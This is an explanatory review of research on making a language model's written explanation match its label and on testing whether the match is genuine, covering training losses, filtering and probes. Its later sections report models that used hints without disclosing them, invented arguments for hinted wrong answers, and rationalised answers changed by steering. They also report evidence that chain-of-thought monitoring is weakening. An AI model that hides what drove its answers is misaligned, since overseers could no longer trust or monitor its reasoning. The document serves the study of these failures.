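# Training a model's explanation to agree with its label, and testing whether the agreement is real

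## Explanations, labels and the kinds of agreement between them

A language model can answer a question and write an explanation that justifies the answer. In fact-checking or proof checking, the answer is usually a label from a short fixed list, such as "supported" or "proof rejected". Papers also call the explanation a rationale, or a chain of thought when it comes before the answer. People read the explanation to decide how far to trust the label, which only makes sense if the two are connected. Ordinary training does not guarantee that they are. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for ways to connect them and to test whether an apparent connection is real.

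*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 statements that annotators made by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, one statement is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The correct label is SUPPORTS, because one Wikipedia sentence locates the riots in Los Angeles County and another says that county is the country's most populous.

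The notation follows *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026). The input x is the evidence plus the statement, r is the explanation, c is the label the model commits to (for "claim", the paper's term), and y is the correct label. People supplied y in FEVER; in other settings a verifier, which is a program such as a proof checker or a game engine, computes it. A good output for the riots example would be an r such as "The riots happened in Los Angeles County, the most populous county in the USA", followed by c = SUPPORTS.

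### Four questions about one output

The explanation r and the label c agree if a reader who saw x and r, but not c, would pick c. The label is correct if c equals y. Causal use means that r affects c, so that a different explanation would have led to a different label. Faithfulness means that r describes what actually produced c.

A reader can check agreement and correctness, but testing causal use requires an experiment on the model. Faithfulness is harder still to test. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

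Any of these properties can hold while another fails. Suppose the model writes that the riots took place in the city of Los Angeles, that a city is not a county, and that the statement is therefore false, and then outputs REFUTES. The explanation and label agree, but both are wrong. A training signal that rewarded only agreement would score this output as highly as the right one. If the model instead outputs SUPPORTS after an explanation that concludes the evidence names no county, the label is correct but the explanation contradicts it. *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in fact-checking models, whose explanations can begin with true statements and drift into contradicting the verdict.

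Causal use and faithfulness can also occur without each other. Suppose a model has learned to accept any statement that doesn't contain the word "not". It therefore favours SUPPORTS, writes the sentence about Los Angeles County, and then uses that sentence when it produces the label. Replacing the sentence with one that argues the opposite flips the label, so r affects c. But r is unfaithful because it omits the rule that led the model to write it. Conversely, a model might output its label first and then accurately report that it matched the county in one passage with the county in the other. That explanation is faithful but comes too late to affect the label. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call causal use "causal faithfulness" and call faithfulness in the sense used here "explanatory faithfulness".

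In one example from their experiments, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to decide whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building implies that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers inserted the word "greyish" before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation agrees with the label, and the label is correct, but the word that changed the label does not appear in the explanation.

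A reader would probably find that explanation convincing. This is usually called plausibility, and it is no substitute for any of the four properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another component's decisions. This training encourages convincing text but does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

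### Three orders of generation

What an explanation can do for a label depends partly on which comes first. Sun gives the standard formulas, which look like this in the notation above:

- Explain, then answer: r ~ p(r | x), then c ~ p(c | x, r).
- Answer, then explain: c ~ p(c | x), then r ~ p(r | x, c).
- Both together, from shared hidden states: (r, c) ~ p(r, c | x).

When the model writes the explanation r before the label c, the explanation can affect the label but doesn't have to, because the model still has access to the input x and can ignore r. A stricter version removes x and draws c from p(c | r), so the label can depend on the input only through the explanation. When the model gives the label first, the explanation can't affect it. Agreement is then easy to achieve because the model can use c when writing r, but the explanation may or may not be faithful.

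The joint formula does not specify whether the label or the explanation comes first, since the same joint probability factors either way. That depends on the architecture. Some joint models have a classifier that predicts the label from the same internal vectors that feed the text generator. Others generate the label and explanation as one string. If the label comes first in that string, the model answers before it explains, even if it is described as a joint model.

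Order also affects accuracy, but the results don't clearly favour one order. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders on document tasks and found significant differences for GPT-4 on three datasets, mostly in favour of answering first, and none for Gemini 1.5. Both models are now several generations old. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images as well as text. It found that explaining first worked reliably only in larger models, while answering first produced fewer formatting errors.

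### Early work

The first large experiments used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the correct labels in an existing corpus of 570,000 such pairs. Workers highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using them.

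The team trained models in both orders. The answer-first model had a label accuracy of 83.96%, close to the 84.01% of the same model without explanations, but in a hand-checked sample only 34.68% of the explanations it attached to correct labels were correct. The best explain-first model passed its explanation, without x, to a separate network that chose the label. Label accuracy fell to 81.71% and the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The models also differed in more than order. The team selected the answer-first model for label accuracy and the explain-first models for the quality of their text, and the best explain-first model also had an attention mechanism. Without attention, the share of correct explanations was 49.8%.

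The strict version could work because the label can nearly always be inferred from the human explanation in e-SNLI. A network given only the explanation predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. Camburu and colleagues warned that this is specific to their dataset, since the same explanation can be correct for different labels. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park".

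A year later, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) attacked the explain-first model in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a second network to do the reverse, generating a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They turned each of the original model's explanations into a contradictory one (by deleting "not", for instance) and used the second network to generate a matching hypothesis. They then fed that hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it produced the contradictory explanation word for word. Starting from 9,824 test items, they found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. They judged 82% of a sample of 100 new hypotheses realistic, which implies about 443 distinct pairs with realistic hypotheses.

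In one pair, the model labelled a snowboarder as outside in the snow because "Snowboarding is done outside", and then rejected the simpler hypothesis that he was outside because "Snowboarding is not done outside". In the second output, the explanation and label agree, but both are wrong. We can't tell from the contradiction whether one of the explanations misdescribes the decision, or the model decided badly and the explanation describes that decision accurately.

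Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, examined the agreement between label and explanation inside the model. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a text-to-text network, on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. They first tested the strict explain-first design and found it inadequate. On one version of CoS-E, a network given only the human-written explanation and the answer choices reached 68.63% accuracy, while one also given the question reached 80.84%. People write explanations to go with a question, so even a good explanation can be useless without it.

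Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether labels and explanations depend on the same things in joint models, which in their study wrote the label first and the explanation after it. In one test they added random noise to the input and checked whether labels and explanations broke down at the same noise level. They did, and on CoS-E both held up to a noise variance of about 15 and collapsed by about 20. In the other test they used gradients, which measure how strongly each input word influences an output, to find the words that mattered most for the label. When they masked those words and retrained the model, the explanations got worse by more than they did when random words were masked. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise hurt the labels more than masking random words did.

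The paper treats this association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which seems right. The noise test is the weaker of the two tests. At a noise variance of 20, the model was writing "a hamburger is a hamburger". When the input is that corrupted, the label and the explanation will both fail, whether or not they are related.

### What training and measurement act on

Most language models learn from a next-token loss. For a text of tokens w₁, w₂, … (words or pieces of words), the loss is the sum over positions t of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), so it falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. In a training example, the text is x followed by r and c, in whichever order the designer chose.

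The model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers commonly average the hidden states over an explanation's tokens to get one vector for the whole explanation.

A linear classifier multiplies such a vector by a matrix of learned weights to produce one score per label. If it predicts the label well on examples it was not trained on, the label is decodable from the explanation's hidden states. The classifier is called a probe if it is used only for measurement, and a consistency head if its error is also used to train the model.

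Reinforcement learning scores finished outputs instead. In the group-based version, the model samples k outputs for the same x, and a reward function gives each a score Rᵢ. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score to get Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, and makes outputs with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Hase and Potts (2026) use a similar method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In one of their settings, they sample 16 explanations per question and score each by whether a simulator (a second model) can use it to predict the first model's answer to a related question. They then train the first model towards the explanations that pass and away from those that fail.

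### Three forms of surface agreement

An explanation can agree with its label by some measure even if it neither describes nor drives the process that produced the label. This surface agreement takes three forms, and a different kind of evidence reveals each one.

The simplest is leakage, where the wording reveals the label without giving a reason. For example, "The evidence confirms the statement" matches the label SUPPORTS but doesn't explain why it applies. In e-SNLI, annotators tended to write "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailment. The e-SNLI team had searched for the least informative of these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of cases the search caught, but the 2019 study still found that the explanations largely followed templates specific to each label. A classifier can therefore recover a label from either a real reason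 or a turn of phrase, and the 96.83% accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

In the second form, the label can be read from the model's hidden states over the explanation, but not from its text. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a model on computer code until a classifier could read properties of the code from those hidden states with 98.6% accuracy. When given a sorting routine, a model trained this way output the correct labels but fluently explained how to add up a list.

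The third is a text that the model writes to fit an answer it has already settled on. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in five small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began. The probe's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. The explanation seems to help determine the answer on logical deduction, and to do so much less on the other tasks.

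A good probe score does not prove that the model has decided on an answer, though. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a model's hidden states just before its reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate answer. Their probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The problem is not universal, since the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming candidate in another model on another task. But researchers may mistake a probe's detection of the next word for evidence of a decision.

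Cox and colleagues' steering experiment provides better evidence than the probe. They added the probe's "yes" direction to the hidden states during generation, and answers flipped more often than under equally large changes in unrelated directions. In one case the model supported its new answer by asserting that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool. Steering the decision changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalised the change.

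An explanation can change a model's answer even when the model could have settled on that answer without it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning with a planted mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task.

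## Why ordinary training does not tie the explanation to the label

The usual way to teach a model to explain its labels is to fine-tune it on examples that contain both, using the next-token loss. If the explanation comes first, the loss on one example splits into two terms:

−log p(r, c | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(c | x, r)

The explanation term, −log p(r | x), falls as the model gets better at predicting the wording of the explanations in the training data. The label term, −log p(c | x, r), falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. The model can use both x and r to predict the label, but the formula doesn't require it to use r. If the model can predict the label from x alone, it can bring the label term to zero without using the explanation.

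In the Rodney King example, x contains the two Wikipedia sentences needed to determine the label. One model might match the counties while processing those sentences, then give SUPPORTS a probability of 1 regardless of the explanation it writes. Another might reach SUPPORTS only by using the sentence about Los Angeles County that it wrote in its explanation. If their explanations are equally predictable, the two models have the same loss.

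### What the explanation adds once the input is known

Better training data would not change this. Suppose every explanation is true, relevant and leads to the correct label. Let H(c | x) be the lowest average label term that any predictor could reach from x alone, and H(c | x, r) the lowest it could reach from x and r together. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(r; c | x) = H(c | x) − H(c | x, r)

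The difference H(c | x) − H(c | x, r) measures how much the explanation r reveals about the label c to someone who already knows the input x. When x determines c, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a given proof, H(c | x) is zero. H(c | x, r) can't be negative or exceed H(c | x), so it is also zero. The difference is then zero however good the explanation is.

A model that writes one fixed explanation r for each input x and then derives the label c from it also has I(r; c | x) = 0, so models trained this way don't necessarily ignore their explanations. But the loss is the same for that model and for one that never uses r to choose the label. Putting the label first doesn't help, because c then adds nothing to an ideal prediction of r either. To make training favor one of these models over the other, researchers have to add something to the objective. *Monitorability Is Trainable*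 (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), for example, adds a reward for explanations that carry information about the model's own output.

The result changes if people disagree about the label. Suppose 80% of annotators choose SUPPORTS for some statement and 20% choose REFUTES, and each writes an explanation for their own choice. The best predictor that sees only x then has an average label term of 0.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The explanation reveals which label its writer chose, so a model that reads r can reduce this term to zero, but it doesn't need to use the reasons in r to do so. In e-SNLI, the words "Just because" are a strong clue to the neutral label, and a model that learned only to spot them would get much of the same reduction.

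The calculation also assumes an ideal predictor, but a real network can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. A long chain of deductions may exceed that limit, and then writing out the steps does lower the label term. This probably happened in Cox and colleagues' logical deduction task. Difficulty is probably the main thing in ordinary training that pushes a model to use its explanation, and it does so only as long as the model predicts the label better with the explanation than without it.

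### How little the label weighs

The label is also a small part of the loss. Suppose a 40-token explanation contributes 20 nats. If the label is one token with two equally likely values, guessing it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Predicting the label perfectly lowers the total from 20.69 to 20, or by about 3%. Reducing the loss on the explanation's wording by 5% lowers the total by 1 nat, more than a perfect label can. With three labels, as in FEVER, predicting the label perfectly lowers the loss by at most 1.10 nats, or about 5% of the total.

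A model can therefore learn to write fluently before it learns to label accurately. Ananthula and Kumarappan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 proofs with short explanations and accept-or-reject labels. With the next-token loss alone, the model's label accuracy was 51.0%, which is close to chance because the two labels were almost equally common. One version with an added consistency loss reached 99.0% on the same proofs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the low accuracy.

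The 3% figure is only a rough guide, though. An explanation can take many forms, so no model can reduce the explanation's 20 nats to zero. Once a model has learned the usual wording, the label may be one of the few things left to improve. A designer can also give the label term a larger weight. Longer training and a larger weight should both make the labels more accurate, but the model can still predict them from x alone.

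### A synthetic test

Ananthula and Kumarappan also built an artificial task to test what happens without the consistency loss. Each example comes from one of eight situations (called latent states), which determines both the label and the templates for the explanation. The small run made five passes through 512 training examples, and the larger run made 30 passes through 5,120. In a harder version, explanations for different situations shared about half their token positions.

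The researchers measured decodability by the consistency head's accuracy. They also shuffled the labels at test time as a control. With eight labels, chance accuracy is 12.5%.

| Run without a consistency loss | Label accuracy | Head accuracy | Head accuracy, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75.0% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Larger | 100% | 8.8% | 16.4% |
| Overlapping wording | 100% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

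The paper concludes that a model can learn to output correct labels without learning to make the hidden states over its explanation predict those labels. This conclusion would fit the argument above, but the head scores are too low to be good evidence for it.

If the hidden states carried no information about the label, and the eight labels were equally common, any classifier, trained or not, would score about 12.5%. A score reliably below that means the head's predictions vary with the label but are wrong more often than chance. The shuffled control also suggests this, because shuffling breaks any relation between the hidden states and the labels, and it raised the head's score in all three runs. Some of this may be noise, but if it isn't, the hidden states contained information about the label and the head mapped it to the wrong labels.

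An untrained head could score 0% even if the hidden states separate the eight situations perfectly. A trained classifier would recover every label from those hidden states, but the untrained head's random starting weights assign an arbitrary label to each situation. If each assignment is like a random draw from the eight labels, the chance that all eight are wrong is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%.

The paper confirms that this happened in its experiment on the board game Go, where the head had to predict which of ten bands a player's chance of winning fell into. The head received no training signal in the two baselines, and scored 1.6% in one and 25.1% in the other. The two extreme bands held 56% of the positions, so an untrained head could score fairly well or very badly depending on which bands its random weights led it to predict.

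Its experiment on computer code looks similar. Twelve heads predicted properties such as running time, and they averaged 28.6% when trained without a consistency loss. Heads trained on random labels averaged 56.2%. A head can learn little from random labels except which values are common, so the heads trained without the consistency loss apparently hadn't learned which values were common.

For the synthetic runs, then, the evidence strongly suggests an untrained head but doesn't confirm it. An easy check would be to freeze the baseline model, fit a new linear classifier to its hidden states over the training explanations, and score the classifier on explanations it hasn't seen. A high score seems likely, since even in the harder version about half the token positions differ between situations.

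The same paper provides better evidence from swap tests, in which the researchers replaced an explanation with one written for another situation. The baseline's label never followed the new explanation in the larger run, but always did in the run with overlapping wording. Both models had a label accuracy of 100% on ordinary examples, so the next-token loss had produced one model whose label didn't depend on the explanation and another whose label did. We would expect this from the split loss, since the label term can reach zero either way. Copying hidden states from one run into another gave an intermediate result, changing 31% of the baseline's labels. We can't tell from these runs why the two models differed.

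The swap result also undermines the head scores. In the run with overlapping wording, the head scored 4.7% on a model whose label followed the explanation every time. For the label to follow the explanation, the hidden states over the explanation must have contained the information at some layer. The head reads only the final layer, and the information may have faded by then, but the simpler answer is that the head was untrained.

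### Rewarding only the final answer

In its most common setup, reinforcement learning does not solve this problem, even though the model writes its own explanation before it answers. The reward depends only on whether the answer c is correct, and training raises the probability of every token in an output that scores above its group's average, including the tokens of the explanation. A muddled or false explanation therefore becomes more likely when it happens to precede a correct answer.

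This still improves on the next-token loss in one respect. If some explanations lead to correct answers more often than others, training makes those explanations more common. But if the model would give the same answer after any explanation, all its explanations get the same average reward, and training has no systematic effect on which one it writes.

Even when the explanation matters, a single answer is a noisy measure of its worth. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*. GRPO is a group-based form of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, and had it write four explanations per question and then four answers after each explanation.

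They gave each explanation the average reward of its four answers, and computed two advantages. A(thᵢ) compares explanation i with the other explanations, and A(ansᵢⱼ) compares its answer j with all sixteen answers. They called an explanation and answer inconsistent when the two advantages had opposite signs:

inconsistency rate = share of pairs (i, j) with A(thᵢ) · A(ansᵢⱼ) < 0

The rate was 25.65% when the model had to predict the path of a movement and 24.83% when it had to locate objects in images.

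The measure compares rewards, not meanings, so this does not mean that a quarter of answers contradict their explanations. Suppose there are two explanations with four answers each. Three answers are right after the better explanation, and one is right after the worse. The better explanation's wrong answer and the worse explanation's right answer both count as inconsistent. That makes two pairs out of eight, or 25%, even if every answer makes sense with its explanation. An answer that scores just below average after an explanation that scores just above average also counts as much as a complete reversal.

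The figure does show how often training assigns credit in the wrong direction. Ordinary GRPO samples one answer per explanation and gives both the same advantage. If these rates carry over, as Wang and colleagues argue they should because the sampling settings are the same, training pushes roughly a quarter of explanations in the opposite direction from the one their average answer would justify. This happens because the explanation only loosely determines the answer. With the explanation held fixed, the best and worst of four answers in object detection differed by an average of 0.30 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

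Sampling several answers per explanation reduces the noise in each explanation's score. If the rewards for answers that follow an explanation have a variance of σ², the average reward of M answers has a variance of σ²/M. Sampling more explanations with one answer each doesn't reduce this noise.

The effect was large in a simulated robot task, where the model chose where a suction cup should grip an object. On familiar types of object, the model succeeded 10.75% of the time after ordinary training with four explanations per question and one answer per explanation. A version trained to answer without an explanation, using sixteen answers per question, did about as well, at 10.60%. With four explanations and four answers for each, also sixteen answers in total, success rose to 31.40%, so the explanations had evidently become useful. But a useful explanation can still leave out what produced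 the answer, and the reward doesn't penalise the omission.

### Hints the model uses but does not mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on such omissions. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint about the answer and then with one. Some hints were remarks such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]", and others were pieces of data attached to the question. The hinted answer was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. After checking that a model had used the hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

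Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 39% of the time. On prompts that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

The researchers expected that training on harder problems would help, because a model that depends more on its chain of thought might put more of its real reasoning there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for the final result. Mentions of the hints increased by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The gains then stopped, and even with much more training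 the rate of mentions never exceeded 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

A further experiment rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings its explanations disclosed that it had used the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often made up an argument for the wrong answer. On a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, for example, it might follow a hint towards fish and write a long case for fish without mentioning the hint. The reward was the same whether or not the model disclosed the hint. Earlier training may also have discouraged mentioning hints, so the reward may not fully account for the omissions.

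These results concern faithfulness more than causal use. A model that doesn't mention a hint it used may still need its invented argument to reach the hinted answer, and counting mentions can't rule that out. Anthropic also notes that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that a harder task might force a model to reveal how it reached its answer.

Later tests support that caveat. Arav Dhoot compared eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones. When a hint required computation to get an answer, the models had to write the computation out. This matches the effect of difficulty on the label term, where the text becomes informative when the model needs it.

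### Better models need the text less

Newer models can be easier or harder to read, depending on what one measures. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used then had not made monitoring meaningfully harder. Monitoring here means using the chain of thought to identify what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. This worked far better than looking only at the model's actions and final outputs.

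A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had expected. The paper drew on tests that the institute runs on leading models before their release. Monitorability covers more than the link between an explanation and a label, so this evidence is indirect.

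OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) identifies a cause that affects the link more directly. It found that models do better without written reasoning when their base model, the model before fine-tuning, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the ordinary training objective lowers it. Some changes to the architecture also improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

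*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the fine-tuned model can do without a chain of thought. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other things that improve with it, such as model size and data. The distinction may not matter much to anyone who relies on the explanation, though, because these things tend to improve together.

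The better a model predicts the label from x alone, the less its explanation can reduce the label term. Suppose a model that looks only at x gives its favoured label a 70% probability on a two-way task, and that label is correct 70% of the time. Its average label term is 0.61 nats, and a fully informative explanation could remove all of that. If a better base model is right 99% of the time from x alone and gives its favoured label a 99% probability, the explanation can remove at most 0.06 nats. The better model may still use its explanation, as Cox and colleagues' models did when they followed planted mistakes on a task they could mostly do without reasoning. But on the two-way task, next-token training gives it about a tenth as much to gain from doing so.

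## Choosing training examples in which explanation and label match

The most direct way to make explanation and label agree is to train on examples in which they already match. Many examples don't match, because people write careless explanations and models write worse ones. The training data in Ananthula and Kumarappan's code experiment included mismatched pairs. Before removing such pairs, a designer has to decide which label the explanation should match.

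### What the explanation should agree with

The target can be the correct label y, a verifier's verdict or the model's own answer c. The choice matters most when the model is wrong, for example if it answers REFUTES to the statement about the Rodney King riots when the correct label is SUPPORTS.

When y is the target, training favours an explanation that places the riots in Los Angeles County and concludes that the evidence supports the statement. Unless the model's label also changes from REFUTES to SUPPORTS, the output contradicts itself. A reader who notices the contradiction knows that something is wrong, but an explanation that argues for SUPPORTS is unlikely to describe how the model arrived at REFUTES.

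With c as the target, training favours a coherent but wrong output, such as the label REFUTES paired with the earlier argument that a city is not a county. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, defend this choice on the grounds that an interpretable system should show why it made a prediction, even a bad one. Their view seems right for anyone who wants faithful explanations, but an explanation that supports c may not be the reason the model chose c. The designer also needs a separate training signal for correctness.

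A sound verifier's verdict equals y, so using it in place of y has the same effect on a wrong answer. The advantage of a verifier such as a proof checker is that it can label any number of new proofs, including the model's own. However, its verdict covers only what it checks, and if the checker has a bug, the model learns to justify the wrong verdicts that the bug causes.

In supervised fine-tuning, the conflict between y and c arises only when the model is used, because during training the designer writes y where the model's answer would go. The model has been trained only on explanations that match the label beside them, so it will probably write matching explanations for its wrong answers too. Training towards y can therefore produce the coherent errors we would expect from training towards c.

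Most of the basic supervised recipes date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers tested them on models with 60 million to 8 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The recipes still show what each kind of filter or loss can and can't do.

### A teacher that knows the label

Paying people to write explanations is expensive, so researchers often have a larger model, the teacher, write them instead. The teacher receives the input x and the label y and writes an explanation r. Researchers then train a smaller model, the student, with the usual loss, −log p(r, y | x).

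A teacher model that is told the answer can still write an explanation that fails to justify it. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as a teacher on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts. When the teacher wrote the most probable token at each step, annotators found that only 48% of its explanations justified the answer.

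The researchers changed how the teacher chose its words. At each step, it picked the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | x, y, t₍<₎) + log [P(t | x, y, t₍<₎) / P(t | x, y′, t₍<₎)]

Here t₍<₎ is the text so far and y′ is a wrong answer or a blank. The second term favours tokens that become more probable when the teacher is given the correct answer. When y′ was a wrong answer, the share of explanations that justified the answer rose to 63%, and the share that added information rose from 65% to 82%. The annotators had only fair agreement, so these figures are rough.

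This method, called contrastive decoding, favours better reasons but also favours wording that gives the answer away, because the tokens that depend most on the answer are often the ones that state it. If the answer is no, for example, the word "not" in a concluding sentence gets a large boost.

### Filtering the pairs

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) filtered a model's explanations of its own answers without using the correct labels. They first fine-tuned a small model on 48 examples and had it answer new questions and explain its answers. They then rewrote each output as a premise and a hypothesis, and averaged the scores of three off-the-shelf entailment models. In one task, the model had to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences. It picked "I drove my computer to the gas station" and explained that you can't drive a computer. The researchers used the explanation as the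 premise and the chosen sentence as the hypothesis, and looked for a contradiction between them.

ZARA kept an output if the required relation had a probability above 0.9, or above 0.8 on a task about offensive posts. The researchers then retrained the original model on the 48 examples plus the kept outputs. The accuracy of the model with 2.7 billion parameters rose by 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points on the four tasks. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on commonsense questions.

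Choosing examples in which the explanation matches the label can let through a wrong label if its explanation supports it. One model was asked where Danny might have been if he missed a flight because he stayed too long in an object made for relaxing. It answered "couch" and explained that a couch is such an object, but the correct answer was "bed". Chen and colleagues relied on such mistakes being uncommon. When human judges found an explanation plausible, the answer was correct 92% to 97% of the time on three tasks, but only 77% on commonsense questions.

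For e-SNLI, ZARA's filter gave an entailment model the original premise plus the explanation as the premise, and the original hypothesis as the hypothesis. An entailment model can often find the right relation between the original sentences without the explanation, so a useless explanation may pass whenever the label is right. Running the filter again without the explanation would show how often this happens. ZARA's gains in accuracy don't show that the filter removes useless explanations, because selecting correct labels would improve accuracy even if the explanations were irrelevant.

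Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, used the correct answer as the target and tested each explanation on more than one question. Their method, CREST, samples 16 explanations for a multiple-choice question. It then gives each explanation back to the model with a follow-up question about every option, asking whether that option is correct. If there are F options, the scores are:

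- z = 1 if the explanation led to the correct answer, and 0 otherwise
- z̃ = the number of follow-up questions answered correctly, from 0 to F

CREST keeps an explanation for fine-tuning if z = 1 and z̃ ≥ F − t, where t is the number of failures the designer tolerates. A second stage trains the model to prefer explanations with higher scores over those with lower ones. The accuracies for Llama 3 8B were:

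| Training | ReClor (logic) | ARC (science) | CSQA (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a correct answer | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Follow-up filter added | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Filter and preferences | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Labels only | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

The follow-up questions helped, but fine-tuning on labels alone was still much better on ReClor, and with Gemma 7B it was better on all three datasets. A designer who wants only accurate labels may therefore not need the explanations. The best filter was also fairly loose. On ReClor, it removed only explanations that failed every follow-up question.

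CREST's rejected explanations show the effect of its choice of target. On CSQA, which has five options, about 60% of the explanations that led to a wrong answer passed exactly three follow-up questions. A coherent argument for a wrong option would also pass exactly three, because it fails on the option it defends and on the correct one. Many of these explanations probably agreed with the model's own answer. If CREST had used that answer, c, as its target, they would have passed all five.

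### Adding a term to the loss

Filtering leaves the next-token loss unchanged, so a student can still predict the label from x and ignore even a perfect explanation. SCOTT addresses this with explanations for wrong answers. The teacher receives a wrong answer y′ as if it were correct and writes an explanation r′ for it. The student then reads x and r′ and has to produce y′, with the loss

−log p(y′ | x, r′)

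This term applies only to the answer, so the student doesn't learn to write r′. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus this term.

If the same question appears with different answers, the question alone no longer determines the label, so the explanation can add information. Wang and colleagues weaken this effect by also putting a tag in the input that marks each example as factual or counterfactual. On a yes-or-no question, a student that knows the correct answer can give it under the factual tag and reverse it under the counterfactual tag, without reading the explanation. With five options, the student can't tell from the counterfactual tag which of the four wrong answers to give, so the explanation can add up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information. Under the factual tag, the student can still ignore the explanation.

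Some of the effect carried over in practice. The researchers replaced half the tokens in the student's explanations at random and measured how much its accuracy fell. When the student had been trained on human explanations, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell by as little as 1.1 points, so it was largely ignoring them. Accuracy fell more for students trained on contrastive explanations, and adding the counterfactual loss increased the drop further. Accuracy on intact explanations stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their explanations, as we would expect if they could predict more labels from x.

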